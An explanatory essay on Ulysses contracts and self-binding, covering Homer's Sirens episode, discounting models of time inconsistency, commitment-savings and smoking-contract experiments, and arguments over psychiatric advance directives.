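# Ulysses contracts: binding oneself against a foreseen loss of judgment

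## What is a Ulysses contract?

A Ulysses contract is an arrangement a person makes for others to hold them to a decision, even if they later ask to be released. People make one when they expect that they will later judge badly and want to be released. The name comes from the Greek legend of Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek), who had his crew tie him to the mast before his ship passed the Sirens. The term is used mostly in psychiatry. According to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, advocates have promoted such arrangements since the 1970s as a way for people with severe episodic mental illness to limit the damage of an episode. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* lists two older names, "psychiatric will" and "binding voluntary commitment". Economists, philosophers and constitutional lawyers have also borrowed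 the story.

The practice is much older than the name. In *On Anger*, Seneca described people who handled wine badly and told their servants to take them away from the party. He also mentioned people who knew that sickness made them lose control, so they ordered that nobody obey them while they were ill.

### The story in Homer

This account follows A. T. Murray's 1919 translation of Homer's *Odyssey*, because retellings differ and some of the differences matter later. The goddess Circe takes Ulysses aside and warns him about the Sirens, whose song beguiles everyone who hears it. The men who listened never went home, and their bones lie in a heap around the meadow where the Sirens sit. Circe tells Ulysses to knead some wax and plug his crew's ears with it. If he wants to hear the song himself, the crew should bind him hand and foot, upright at the mast, and tie the rope ends to the mast.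 If he begs them to untie him, they should bind him with more rope.

Ulysses passes this on to the crew, but says that Circe told him to listen, when she had only allowed it. The wind drops. He cuts up a cake of wax with his sword, softens it in his hands and in the sun, and plugs the men's ears with it. They tie him up and row. When the ship is within shouting distance of the island, the Sirens begin to sing. They offer him pleasure, but also knowledge of everything that Greeks and Trojans suffered at Troy and everything that happens on earth. Thomas Van Nortwick and Rob Hardy, in their edition for the Dickinson College Commentaries (2024), connect the offer with a curiosity that had already put the crew in danger more than once. Ulysses wants to stay and listen. His men can't hear him, so he orders them to free him by signalling with his eyebrows. They keep rowing, and two of them, Perimedes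 and Eurylochus, get up and tie him tighter. Once the ship is out of earshot, the crew take out the wax and untie him.

Later versions sometimes add details that are not in Homer, such as sailors with drawn swords or a song that drives Ulysses mad. In Homer, Ulysses knows where he is and gives his men a clear order, for a reason that a curious man might well act on. This makes the case much harder than if he had gone mad.

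### The parts of the arrangement

The episode has five parts: a binder, a foreseen bad state, a trigger, an enforcer and terms of release. Every later version needs some equivalent of each.

Ulysses is the binder, and the bad state he foresees is the one in which he hears the song and wants to stop the ship. A binder needs grounds for thinking that the later judgment will be worse, not just that one's wants will change. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, describes Mark, an eleven-year-old who thinks girls are "totally yucky" but can tell from watching slightly older boys that he will soon think otherwise. Mark has no reason to bind himself to a life without girls, because he has no reason to distrust the judgment he will have at sixteen. Ulysses had Circe's warning, and the bones of the Sirens' earlier victims, as evidence that his later judgment would be worse.

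The trigger is the condition that brings the commitment into force. Homer's story has two triggers. The crew ties the captain up when the ship approaches the island, and adds more ropes when he pleads to be released. The second trigger is unusual because, in most dealings between adults, saying "stop, I have changed my mind" ends the matter, whereas the captain and crew had agreed that his plea would be a signal to bind him more tightly.

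The crew are the enforcer, the party that holds the binder to the commitment. They are unusually well placed to do this because the wax in their ears keeps them from being tempted by the song or persuaded by Ulysses. They also have their own reason to hold him to it, since they would die too if he steered for the Sirens' meadow.

The original Ulysses contract is weakest in its terms of release. In Murray's text, Ulysses tells the crew when to tighten the ropes but never when to untie him. They free him once the Sirens are out of earshot, and Homer does not explain how men with wax in their ears could tell. The plan worked because the Sirens stayed in one place and the ship sailed past them. Someone who binds themselves against an illness or a political panic has no comparable way to tell that the danger has passed.

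Franklin-Hall (2023), in *Binding the Self*, compresses all this into a definition with two clauses. At an earlier time, *t*1, person A gets person B to agree to two things:

1. B will act at a later time, *t*2, so as to make A abide by A's own earlier intentions.
2. B will ignore A's later attempt to withdraw the authorisation.

The second clause is the more important one. Without it, B could hold A to the plan only until A objected, and A made the plan to guard against that objection. It is also the clause that needs defending, and Franklin-Hall defends it only where the earlier decision better expresses values that A still holds at *t*2. Self-binding directives in psychiatry, in which a patient consents in advance to involuntary treatment, have the same feature. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* distinguishes them from ordinary advance directives on the grounds that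 the patient cannot revoke them in the circumstances for which they wrote them.

Homer's example is a favorable case, though, and does not justify everything now called a Ulysses contract. The dissertation *Ulysses Contracts* (2002) starts from the Homeric passages and finds differences from modern contracts that need their own justification. One difference is that Ulysses chose to enter the bad state so he could hear the song, and could have used the wax himself, whereas nobody with a mental illness chooses the episode. Another is that he was tied up for only a short part of one voyage, while a modern patient may be agreeing to a hospital stay and medication.

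### Promises, resolutions and threats

The person who receives an ordinary promise can release the other party from it, and a Ulysses contract has to remove that power. A lender, for example, can waive a debt, but also has every reason to collect it. The economist Thomas Schelling examined the contrast in his Tanner Lectures, *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982). When friends promise a man that they will frustrate his later wishes for his own good, he is the one who would normally be entitled to release them. When he later does so, they have to decide whether they must keep the promise against his wishes, or even whether they may.

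American law, as Schelling described it then, gave the friends little help. A guest at a weight-loss farm could not authorise the management to hold him once he asked to leave. He could make the fee conditional on their keeping him, but he could not sue them for letting him go. A smoker could not make a binding promise to himself either, since the person who receives a promise can always waive it, and he would do so as soon as he wanted a cigarette. He could get round this by joining the army, because an army has its own interest in keeping its recruits and the law protects that interest. Most vows of self-improvement have no such second party, so nobody else loses anything if, for example, a man who vows to do twenty push-ups before breakfast stays in bed.

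A resolution has no enforcer. Verbeek imagines a Ulysses who works in an office in Troy and walks home past a bar called the Sirens, where his friends are drinking. He decides beforehand to wave and keep walking. The political theorist Jon Elster, whose work on Ulysses shaped much of the later literature, would not count that decision as a commitment. By his definition, as Verbeek reports it, an agent commits herself by acting now to remove some of her later options without adding any. On this view Ulysses should take another street. Verbeek thinks the decision alone gives him some reason to keep walking, because a person with a settled plan has reason not to reopen the question without new information. But Ulysses can still drop the plan when he reaches the bar, and nobody will stop him. Paglieri, in *Ulysses' will*, counts the use of external constraints as a genuine form of self-control,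 but not as willpower.

Some writers use "precommitment" for a whole range of measures, from external to internal. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, place flushing one's cigarettes down the toilet at the external end, a promise to oneself at the internal end, and a public announcement somewhere between. A narrower and more useful sense covers any step a person takes now to remove, delay or penalise their own later options. Flushing the cigarettes is precommitment in this sense, but it is not a Ulysses contract, because no second person has agreed to refuse anything.

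People also bind themselves to influence others. A general burns the bridges behind his army so that the enemy will believe he means to fight. Schelling said in the same lectures that restricting one's own choices gives one influence over the choices of others. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) excludes this kind of commitment from its subject, giving the example of the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which commits Russia to destroying everything in response to any nuclear attack. Russia wanted the device to deter an attack, which it could do only if the enemy knew about it. Ulysses' ropes, by contrast, would have held just as well if the Sirens had known nothing about them.

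Outsiders often cannot tell self-binding from strategy toward other people by reading the terms of a commitment. Bryan and colleagues concede that the difference lies in the motive. A woman who buys a season ticket to the opera because she wants to become more cultured, and doubts she would go otherwise, has bound herself. If she commits to the opera to keep her husband away from a football game, she is bargaining with him.

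### Hard and soft binding

Binding is hard when it removes the later option and soft when it only delays the option or attaches a penalty to it. Kurth-Nelson and Redish mention gambling machines in Australia, Canada and Norway on which players must set a spending limit in advance. The machine shuts down when they reach the limit, so the binding is hard, at least for that machine. A retirement account with a penalty for early withdrawal is soft binding. So is a compulsory wait, which helps if the impulse fades before the wait ends.

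Bryan and colleagues use the same two words differently. They picture a spectrum whose hardest point is the complete removal of an option, but they also call a serious financial penalty hard, and they keep "soft" for commitments with mainly psychological costs, such as a savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". Their runner, Rachel, has a hard commitment in their vocabulary, though she can still pay up and do as she likes. Before a ten-mile training run she signs a contract with a friend: if she walks, she owes the friend $1,000. Let *B*₁ be the benefit of running as she sees it out on the road, and *C*₁ the cost as she feels it there. Without the contract she walks, because *B*₁ is smaller than *C*₁. With it she runs only if

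*B*₁ + 1000 > *C*₁.

If running feels worse than losing $1,000, she walks anyway and loses the money. A penalty therefore works only when the person setting it has guessed the strength of the temptation about right. If she makes walking impossible instead, she doesn't have to guess, but she also can't pay the $1,000 to walk when she twists an ankle at mile three.

Ulysses was under hard binding because he could not undo the knots himself, though his crew could have untied him at any moment. Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, note that in medicine a written contract replaces the ropes, and that it is useless unless other people later respect it. Whatever the wording, how hard a Ulysses contract binds depends on how firmly the enforcer will refuse requests for release.

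### A patient, an assembly and a company

*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has had about twenty hospital admissions. During one manic episode, people stripped his flat of everything, including the bed. His family usually recognise the early signs, but at that stage P resists treatment and appears to be in control, so compulsory treatment comes late. When well, he asks for it to come early, "even if I seem to still have some control". He has listed the signs to watch for, including fast speech, irritability and "bible-bashing". P wants his doctors to follow these instructions even if he resists when manic, as Ulysses's crew followed his earlier orders and kept him tied to the mast.

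A constituent assembly, the body that writes a constitution, can resemble Ulysses. In a calm period, its members might bar later parliaments from suspending the courts by a simple majority, because they expect that a frightened parliament will someday want to. Judges then hold parliament to the rule, as the sailors kept Ulysses tied to the mast. But the assembly mainly binds later generations, who never agreed to be bound. SKEMA's *Ulysses Bound to His Mast* recounts that Elster himself came to stress this difference.

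Another example is a company that develops AI models and publishes, long before its next model is ready, the tests and safeguards it will require before release. Its managers may expect that by release day a competitor will have launched something similar, and that they will then find reasons to call the tests too strict. The bad state here is commercial pressure. It is less clear who the crew are, because the managers who want to ship the model may also be able to rewrite the policy. The motive may also be mixed, since a published rule can both restrain the company and be aimed at regulators or rivals.

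### The request for release

Eventually, the enforcer in each of these settings faces someone who wants to be let go. Krzysztof Pelc, who teaches international relations at Oxford, likes to ask his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, and he opens *Ulysses Unbound* (2026) with the same question. The crew can learn very little from the plea alone, because Ulysses predicted that he would plead, but he would also plead if he had an excellent reason to be untied. If he had spotted a reef that the helmsman had missed, he would have signalled with his eyebrows in the same way, and the crew, unable to hear him, would have tied him more tightly.

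Schelling gives a more everyday example. A smoker arranges to forfeit money whenever someone catches him smoking, with a reward for the informer. Later he learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke, or that new research has shown he is not susceptible to the harm. His reasons for the vow are gone, but he has deliberately left himself no way out. Schelling suggests that when the bound person screams, someone should check why, and the contract should stand if he only wants a cigarette. That would deal with a simple craving but would help less with someone who argues for release. P recalls that during mania everything seems so real that "you think that you are well" and that everybody else has the diagnosis wrong. Staff who hear this from a patient may be unable to tell, as Standing and Lawlor say, whether the patient has truly changed their mind or is starting to relapse.

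The later self may also be better informed. At mile seven, Rachel knows more about the pain of running than she did at her front door, and Bryan and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from her two conflicting choices which Rachel has the facts right. Schelling again gives the worst version. He imagines asking a friend to promise to let him die in certain gruesome circumstances, which he specifies in detail, and to ignore any later request to the contrary. When the circumstances arrive, he pleads for his life, arguing that his earlier self could not have known what he knows now. The friend was warned that he might be speaking out of terror, but still has to consider that he may be right.

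## Why would a rational person remove their own options?

On the standard view in economics, an extra option can't hurt anyone. A diner who can choose among three dishes does at least as well as one who can choose between two, because she can ignore the third. Elster accepts this as the normal case in *Ulysses Revisited* (2000). Most people would rather have more money and more possible jobs and marriage partners. A person who pays to lose an option therefore looks confused.

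The argument assumes that a person will rank the options the same way when she chooses as when she plans. Suppose the diner thinks the third dish is the worst of the three but knows that she will order it once she smells it. By her present standards, the longer menu makes her worse off, so she has a reason to ask the waiter to leave that dish off. Elster gives three reasons why people may choose differently from how they planned: passion, preference change and time inconsistency. Preference change alone is a weak reason for binding, as the case of eleven-year-old Mark showed. Passion and time inconsistency are stronger reasons.

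### Time inconsistency

Time inconsistency is a predictable reversal of preference between planning a choice and making it. The economist Robert Strotz gave the first formal account of it in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He imagined a consumer who makes the best plan he can for using up a fixed stock over a period, and asked whether the consumer would keep to the plan if he were free to reconsider it and nothing unexpected had happened.

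Whether a consumer keeps to his plans depends on why he gives different weights to different dates. Strotz might look forward to drinking champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday, and that reason has the same force in March as in August. But he might also give the champagne less weight because September is a long way off, and this discount shrinks as the date approaches. A consumer who discounts for distance is guaranteed to keep to his plans only if each further unit of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor, so that a reward at delay *D* has weight *k*^*D* for some constant *k*. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, and the consumer confirms the division he made a year earlier. With any other discount function, he will generally want to revise it.

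Strotz supposed that most people start out overvaluing whatever is close, but he did not commit himself to a formula. The psychiatrist George Ainslie derived one from experiments in which subjects divided their choices between two streams of reward according to their size, frequency and immediacy. In the version that Ainslie (2012) uses in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, a reward worth *A* if immediate has, at delay *D*, the value

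*A* / (1 + *kD*),

where *k* now measures impatience. This curve is a hyperbola: it drops steeply over the first short delays and then flattens out. Economists found it awkward to work with, and most of them adopted a substitute from David Laibson, the beta-delta model. An immediate reward keeps its full value *A*, and a delayed one is worth

β × δ^*D* × *A*.

Here δ is an ordinary constant discount factor, and β, a number below 1, further reduces the value of everything that is not available right now.

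Suppose a person can have a reward of 10 on day 10 or 15 on day 11, and that β is 0.5 and δ is 1. With a δ of 1, she doesn't mind an extra day of waiting in itself, but with a β of 0.5, she halves the value of anything she can't have today.

| | 10 on day 10 | 15 on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Value seen from day 0 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Value seen from day 10 | 10 | 7.5 |

On day 0 both rewards lie in the future, so she halves the value of each and plans to wait for the 15. On day 10 the smaller reward is immediate and its value to her doubles, so she takes the 10, although she has learned nothing new. On day 0 she expects a reward worth 5 to her if she stays free and 7.5 if someone holds her to the plan, so she would pay up to 2.5 to be bound. On day 10 she would also pay up to 2.5 to be released, so an enforcer may have to refuse her money as well as her pleas.

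Impatience alone gives a person no reason to remove his own options. Suppose someone has no β and multiplies value by 0.6 for each day of delay. On day 10 he values the later reward at 9, so he takes the 10. He ranked the two rewards the same way on day 0, so he already planned to take the 10 and had no reason to bind himself.

Ainslie's hyperbola produces the same reversal, but earlier. With *k* equal to 1, the smaller reward is worth about 0.91 on day 0 and the larger one 1.25, so the person plans to wait. By day 9 both are worth 5, and on day 10 she prefers the smaller one by 10 to 7.5. In the beta-delta model she could put off binding herself until the evening of day 9, but on the hyperbola she would no longer want to by then.

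Strotz thought that someone who sees this coming can either precommit or settle for consistent planning, his term for choosing the best plan among those she will actually follow. In the example, she would accept that she is going to take the 10 and arrange her other affairs around it. Strotz precommitted by having his university spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He argued that precommitment is always the better strategy under certainty, and that it is rare because people are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, which makes them willing to pay to keep options open too.

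This arithmetic explains why a person with consistent reasoning and accurate beliefs might want to bind themselves, which is all the standard view denied. It doesn't show that the day-0 preference should prevail.

### Passion

The person in the example has her facts right on day 10, but someone who is furious, terrified or manic may get the facts wrong. P, the former electrician with bipolar disorder, was wrong about his own health when he was manic.

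A false belief can produce the same lapse without any discounting. Suppose the person in the example has a β of 1, so she values future rewards fully, but on day 10 panic convinces her that the 15 has only a 60 percent chance of arriving. She now values it at 9 and takes the 10. An observer who saw only her choice could not distinguish her from the person with a β of 0.5.

The cause of the lapse in judgment matters when choosing how to bind oneself. A penalty relies on the later self to weigh it. For the person with a β of 0.5, an immediate fine of 3 is enough, because 10 minus 3 is less than 7.5. If the fine falls due later, she will halve it along with everything else in the future, so it has to exceed 5. But there may be no fine large enough for a man who is certain that he is right, or that nobody will ever collect. Hard binding doesn't rely on the later self's calculations, and neither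 does another technique on Elster's list, keeping oneself from knowing that the option exists.

Some economists have tried to merge the two grounds by treating β as the effect of an aroused appetite or emotion. Ainslie grants that people in an emotional state lean toward smaller, sooner rewards, but he denies that arousal explains every reversal. Putting off a tax return for another day, for example, seems to involve little emotion.

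### Only those who foresee the lapse want ropes

A person who is going to lapse has no reason to bind herself unless she expects to lapse. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin built this into the beta-delta model by separating a person's actual β from the β she expects to have later. A fully naive person expects her later β to be 1. On day 0 she predicts that she will compare 10 with 15 on day 10 and wait, so she declines any offer to bind her, and then takes the 10. A fully sophisticated person correctly expects 0.5, and either buys a penalty above 2.5 for taking the 10 or decides that binding costs too much.

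The people in between can do worse than either. Suppose she expects a β of 0.6. She predicts that on day 10 she will value the later reward at 9, so a fine of just over 1 looks sufficient, and she signs up for 1.5 to be safe. On the day, waiting is worth only 7.5 to her, while taking the 10 and paying the fine leaves her with 8.5, so she takes the 10 and pays. Without the contract she would have had the full 10. John (2018) argues more generally in *When Commitment Fails* that when people choose their own penalties and the decision is all or nothing, any degree of naivety leads them to pick a penalty that is too weak.

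### What happened when banks and gyms offered commitments

If the theory is right, some people should accept restrictions that bring them no other benefit. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested this in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* with the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank in the Philippines. The bank offered 710 randomly chosen clients a savings account that they could not draw on until they reached a date or balance they had chosen, except in emergencies such as illness or a death in the family. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, but 202 clients (28.4 percent) opened it.

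Beforehand, the researchers had asked clients whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or 300 in a month, and then 200 pesos in six months or 300 in seven. About 27 percent were less patient about the near choice than the distant one, as in the worked example. Women with this pattern were 15.8 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account. Among men the difference was small and not statistically significant.

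After a year, average savings among clients offered the account had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) relative to a control group, an increase equal to 81 percent of their starting balances. The increase was significant only at the 10 percent level, and half the accounts received nothing after the opening deposit. Ashraf and colleagues also sent marketers to a third group with the same encouragement to save but no locked account, and the difference in average savings between this group and the clients offered the account could have been due to chance. But clients offered the account were 5.6 percentage points more likely to raise their balances than those who got only the encouragement, and this difference was significant. Clients withdrew the money from only one of the 110 date-based accounts that matured within the year.

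A locked account can also keep money away from a spouse or a cousin, and people may want one for that reason rather than to bind themselves. A contract to quit smoking is a better test of self-binding. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) recruited 2,000 smokers through the same bank and offered 781 of them such a contract. Those who signed paid money into an account for six months, without interest, and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned all the money to those who passed and gave it to charity for those who failed. Eighty-three people (11 percent) signed, and by the end they had deposited about 550 pesos on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

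Six months after the contracts ended, when no money was at stake, the researchers ran a surprise test. Smokers who had been offered a contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, whose pass rate was between about 9 and 15 percent, depending on how one counts the people who were not tested. That is a large effect for an offer that nine in ten people turned down. But 66 percent of those who signed had failed the earlier six-month test and lost their deposits. Giné and colleagues point out that those who failed had usually stopped making deposits early on, so they had less to lose, and that some of them had cut down on smoking.

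John designed a trial that could show who fails to keep a commitment to save. She surveyed 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines and offered half of them an account with fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits and a default penalty that they set themselves. If a client fell three deposits behind, the bank closed the account and charged the penalty (*When Commitment Fails*, a World Bank post published under John's earlier surname, Hofmann). Twenty-seven percent of those offered the account signed up. By their goal dates, the group offered the account had saved an average of 429 pesos more than the control group, which had saved an average of 27 pesos. But 55 percent of those who signed up defaulted and paid between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

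Most clients either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan, a pattern that bad luck doesn't easily explain. John thinks many had set the penalty too low. For a given degree of time inconsistency, people who seemed more aware of it were less likely to sign, but those who did sign chose higher penalties and defaulted less. This fits the woman who expected a β of 0.6 better than it fits Ulysses, who knew exactly how much restraint he needed.

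A gym experiment with 1,248 participants casts doubt on whether people choose commitment contracts to manage self-control problems. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered people contracts to go more often and contracts to go less often. About half of those who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer. The same person is unlikely to need help with both, so much of the take-up must have been error or a vague sense that signing up is a good thing to do. Signing was barely related to measures of time inconsistency, and demand for the contracts fell when the researchers made people more aware of their own inconsistency. The contracts increased exercise, but Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering them left people worse off on balance, and that a plain subsidy per visit would have produced the same change in behaviour more efficiently.

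These results show that a signature doesn't reliably prove that someone has foreseen a lapse, though some signers may have. In a study of drinkers that John includes in her review of the literature, 32 percent still chose payments conditional on a sobriety test when that choice cost them money, which makes it harder to dismiss as noise. Taken together, the trials suggest that some people want to bind themselves and benefit from it, while many others choose commitments that fail to hold them.

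### Resolve without ropes

All of this assumes that the later self will do whatever it then prefers, but some philosophers deny that a rational person must act this way. Edward McClennen argued for resolute choice, in which a person adopts a plan and then carries it out because she adopted it, even if she would choose differently when considering the moment on its own. In the worked example, a resolute person waits on day 10 and gets the 15 without spending anything on ropes. Richard Holton similarly defends resolutions, which he describes as intentions that people form in order to hold out against desires they expect to have. He thinks it can be reasonable to refuse to reconsider them.

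Elster's doubt about this comes from his idea of preference. According to Verbeek, Elster holds that an agent prefers *x* to *y* if and only if she chooses *x* when offered both. If so, nobody can choose against her preference at the time, and a person who expects to prefer the 10 can only change the situation beforehand. Verbeek replies that preferences are comparative judgments of value, and that a person can judge one thing better and still do another. Scott Shapiro tried to rescue resolutions within Elster's framework by suggesting that a genuine decision removes the alternative, leaving nothing to choose. Verbeek objects that deciding would then completely cure weakness of will, which it plainly doesn't.

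Verbeek's reply shows that resolute choice is conceivable but does not explain where a person finds the strength for it. Ainslie proposes that a person can find it by treating today's choice as settling a whole series. Suppose the woman with a β of 0.5 faces three choices like the original one, spaced well apart, and decides all of them on the day when the first 10 is available. Taking the smaller reward each time is worth 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 to her, and waiting each time is worth 3 × 7.5 = 22.5. She therefore prefers to wait, although she would take the first 10 if she considered that choice alone. Ainslie adds that the beta-delta model gives this result only for people who are patient about long delays, as she is with a δ of 1. On his hyperbolic discount curve, distant rewards keep enough value to add up even for an impatient person.

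Some experimental evidence supports this. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello offered students five choices, a few days apart, between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. Many more students took the larger sums when they had to choose for all five occasions at once. Ainslie and a colleague found a similar effect in rats drinking sugar water. But the experimenters did not let the students who chose all at once change their minds later. Someone relying on resolve has to hold herself to her choice, and she can always decide that today is an exception.

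Verbeek's rule against reopening a plan without new information may be enough for the office worker walking past the bar, who knows that his friends' shouting is not new information. The rule helps P much less, because when he is manic he mistakes his sense of being well for new information.

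## By what right does an earlier decision overrule a later one?

A patient who agrees on Monday to an operation can refuse it on Tuesday without giving a reason. Under a Ulysses contract, the doctors are to act on Monday's consent despite Tuesday's refusal, so anyone who defends the contract has to explain what has happened to the patient's power to withdraw. She may have become unable to use it, she may have given it up beforehand, or her refusal on Tuesday may not really express her will.

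The inability is plain in advanced dementia. *New VSED Advance Directive* discusses directives for voluntarily stopping eating and drinking (VSED), in which people ask carers to withhold food and drink by mouth once they reach that stage. Someone who signed one may later show that she wants to drink. The article argues that this does not revoke the directive, because she would have to understand what she was revoking, and that she was revoking it. It also argues that she has not changed her mind in the ordinary sense, which would take a new attitude or belief about surviving into advanced dementia.

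P, the former electrician, is a harder case. Suppose he has signed a directive asking for compulsory treatment as soon as the signs it lists appear. He is now talking fast and preaching at the neighbours, and a nurse has come to take him to hospital. He remembers the directive and can explain what it is for, but he refuses to go, saying he is perfectly well.

Under the scheme that Gergel and Owen propose, P's signs would lead to an assessment of his decision-making capacity, the legal and clinical standard for whether someone can make a particular decision. If he had lost capacity, the staff could treat him. If he still had it, he could revoke the directive. Other writers think a Ulysses contract has to hold even against a competent refusal, or there is little point in signing one. Any argument for binding P therefore needs to be tested both for when he has lost capacity and for when he still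 has it.

### Precedent autonomy

Precedent autonomy is the claim that a person's earlier competent decision keeps its authority after their condition changes. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known case for it in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He distinguished experiential interests, which concern having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from critical interests, which concern whether a life goes well as a whole. Achievement and close relationships are critical interests because people think their lives would be worse without them, even if they never noticed the lack.

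Dworkin also asked why anyone should respect a choice that harms the chooser. As *The problem of value change* recounts, he pointed to people who smoke although they know it is bad for them. We let them, so our reason can't just be that people are the best judges of their own interests. On Dworkin's "integrity view", autonomy matters because it lets people live by their own convictions and character. His argument about advance decisions then runs roughly as follows:

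1. Respecting a person's autonomy means letting her convictions about a good life govern how her life goes.
2. Those convictions can cover a later stage in which she will no longer be able to form any.
3. In that stage she cannot make a new autonomous decision that cancels the old one.
4. So the old decision still governs.

Dworkin's example was Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who spent her days contentedly. He supposed that she had earlier signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she caught after becoming demented. He thought doctors should obey it, both out of respect for her autonomy and for her own good. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* summarizes his view that it would be cruel to put Margo through a period of life that conflicted with her critical interests, even if she had forgotten what they were.

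The third premise matters most for Ulysses contracts. Dworkin imagined a Jehovah's Witness who asks his doctors to refuse him blood even if he later begs for it, and then does beg. Dworkin thought that respect for the man's autonomy did not require the doctors to ignore his plea, because he was competent and had made a fresh decision. The argument therefore does not support holding P to the directive while P still has capacity.

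Precedent autonomy may not support holding P after he has lost the capacity to decide about treatment, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, Dworkin thought the earlier self had authority only once the person had lost the general ability to act from "genuine preference or character or conviction", not just the capacity for one complicated medical decision. A manic P who cannot judge his need for treatment may still preach from conviction. Gergel and Owen apply precedent autonomy at a lower threshold, the loss of capacity to decide about treatment, and need a separate argument for that threshold.

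Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, objected that Dworkin sacrifices the current patient to someone who no longer exists in the relevant sense. A patient's interests, she wrote in a passage quoted in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2024), depend on his current physical and mental capacities. If he can no longer care about dignity or privacy, it is "nonsense" to say that losing them harms him. She also doubted that people who sign know enough about what life with dementia will be like. If Margo enjoys her days and her pneumonia is treatable, Dresser would have it treated.

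Both objections are weaker in P's case. He knows mania from experience. Margo will never again see things as she did when she signed, whereas P probably will in a few months, and he may have lost his furniture by then. Someone who cares only about the patient's present and future, and not at all about his past wishes, still has to consider the months after the episode. But this argument rests on P's welfare, so it would support treating him even if he had never signed anything, and it gives his earlier decision no authority of its own.

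In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputed Dworkin's claim that patients in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can no longer generate critical interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin's notion of autonomy combines two abilities, holding values and working out how to act on them. A woman with Alzheimer's may still value her family even when she is too confused to run her life. Jaworska argues that a person who values something must be able to say what is good about it and recognise that better reasons could change her view, but doesn't need a picture of her life as a whole. As long as a patient can value things in this way, Jaworska holds that her present values take priority over her former ones, and that the people deciding for her should help her live by them.

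Manic P values many things, so whether Jaworska's view protects his refusal of treatment depends on whether the refusal reflects those values. If he still cares about his children and his flat, and refuses only because he falsely believes he is well, then treatment helps him live by his values. If mania has changed the values themselves, her view favours the refusal. Gergel and Owen report that P's regard for his family, his safety and his property does change, which makes the second possibility difficult to dismiss.

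### Will he say thank you?

A second answer rests on what the patient will think after recovering. Alan Stone, a psychiatrist who taught law at Harvard, proposed the "thank you" theory of civil commitment in *Mental Health and Law* (1975). He meant it for involuntary treatment in general. The patient had to be seriously ill, in distress and treatable, and his refusal had to be a product of the illness. Such a patient could be expected to thank the doctors afterwards.

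Applied to self-binding, the argument has two premises: doctors may override a person's refusal if he will endorse this once he has recovered, and P will endorse it. The second premise seems safe, because the directive is good evidence of what P will think when he is well again. But the directive serves only as evidence here. The argument would give P's doctors the same permission if he had signed nothing and they could predict his gratitude in some other way, and it would give them none if they had reason to expect lasting resentment, even if he had signed.

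The first premise is weaker. After watching an early film of *Moby Dick*, Schelling thought it obvious that three sailors were right to hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith burned the stump of his leg to save his life, even though Ahab knew what was at stake and begged them to stop. Schelling thought that in Ahab's place he would thank them afterwards. Then he wondered what his thanks would prove. If someone hurts another man so that Schelling can live, Schelling's gratitude doesn't show that it was right, and the Ahab who gives thanks is no longer the one in pain. Schelling also imagined that the other leg was infected. The grateful patient may now want to take back his thanks, in case anyone concludes that he wants it done again.

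Treatments that act on the mind raise a further problem. A drug or an operation that makes people docile may also make them thankful, and their thanks are then evidence only that the treatment worked. Schelling imagined a reversible lobotomy that switched a person between two personalities. If each personality were glad to exist, each might thank whoever had switched the person to it.

The gratitude counts only if there is some reason to trust it that does not come from the treatment. One such reason would be a patient who had recovered from an episode without coercion and wished that someone had stepped in. P's case is less clear, because treatment has been part of his life since early adulthood. Still, he makes the request between episodes, after living with the damage, and treatment doesn't seem to have made him uncritical, since he says he wants compulsory treatment even though he hates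 it.

### Giving up the power to revoke

If P owns the power to withdraw consent, perhaps he can give it away. This would explain why his signature matters, which the argument from gratitude doesn't. People give up rights over their own lives all the time, by enlisting or by signing contracts they come to regret. *Binding Future Selves* (2014) quotes a description of holding people to commitments they regret as "the very essence of contract". The argument is short:

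1. A competent adult may waive rights that protect only himself.
2. The power to revoke consent to treatment is such a right.
3. P waived it, freely and with good information, for a limited period.
4. So his refusal during that period has no force, whether or not he has capacity.

The argument does not depend on whether the earlier or the later P is wiser. If it works, it justifies the full Ulysses contract and rules out only what P did not agree to or agreed to under pressure.

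John Stuart Mill gave the classic reason for doubting the first premise. In *On Liberty* (1859) he denied that a person may sell himself into slavery. He argued that we let people dispose of themselves because we value their liberty, and that a man who sells himself gives up all later use of it. This argument doesn't extend to P's directive, which covers only a few weeks of treatment. P gets his freedom back at the end, and he can probably do more with it than mania would have let him.

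Another of Mill's arguments applies more directly. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he made an exception to the rule that people are the best judges of their own interests, for someone who tries to decide irrevocably what will be good for him at a distant time. He thought the rule holds when a judgment rests on experience, especially present experience, but not when a person judges before having the experience and can't reverse the judgment afterwards. P can answer this argument better than most because he has had the experience, but a patient signing after one brief episode, or a healthy man worried about his family history, could not.

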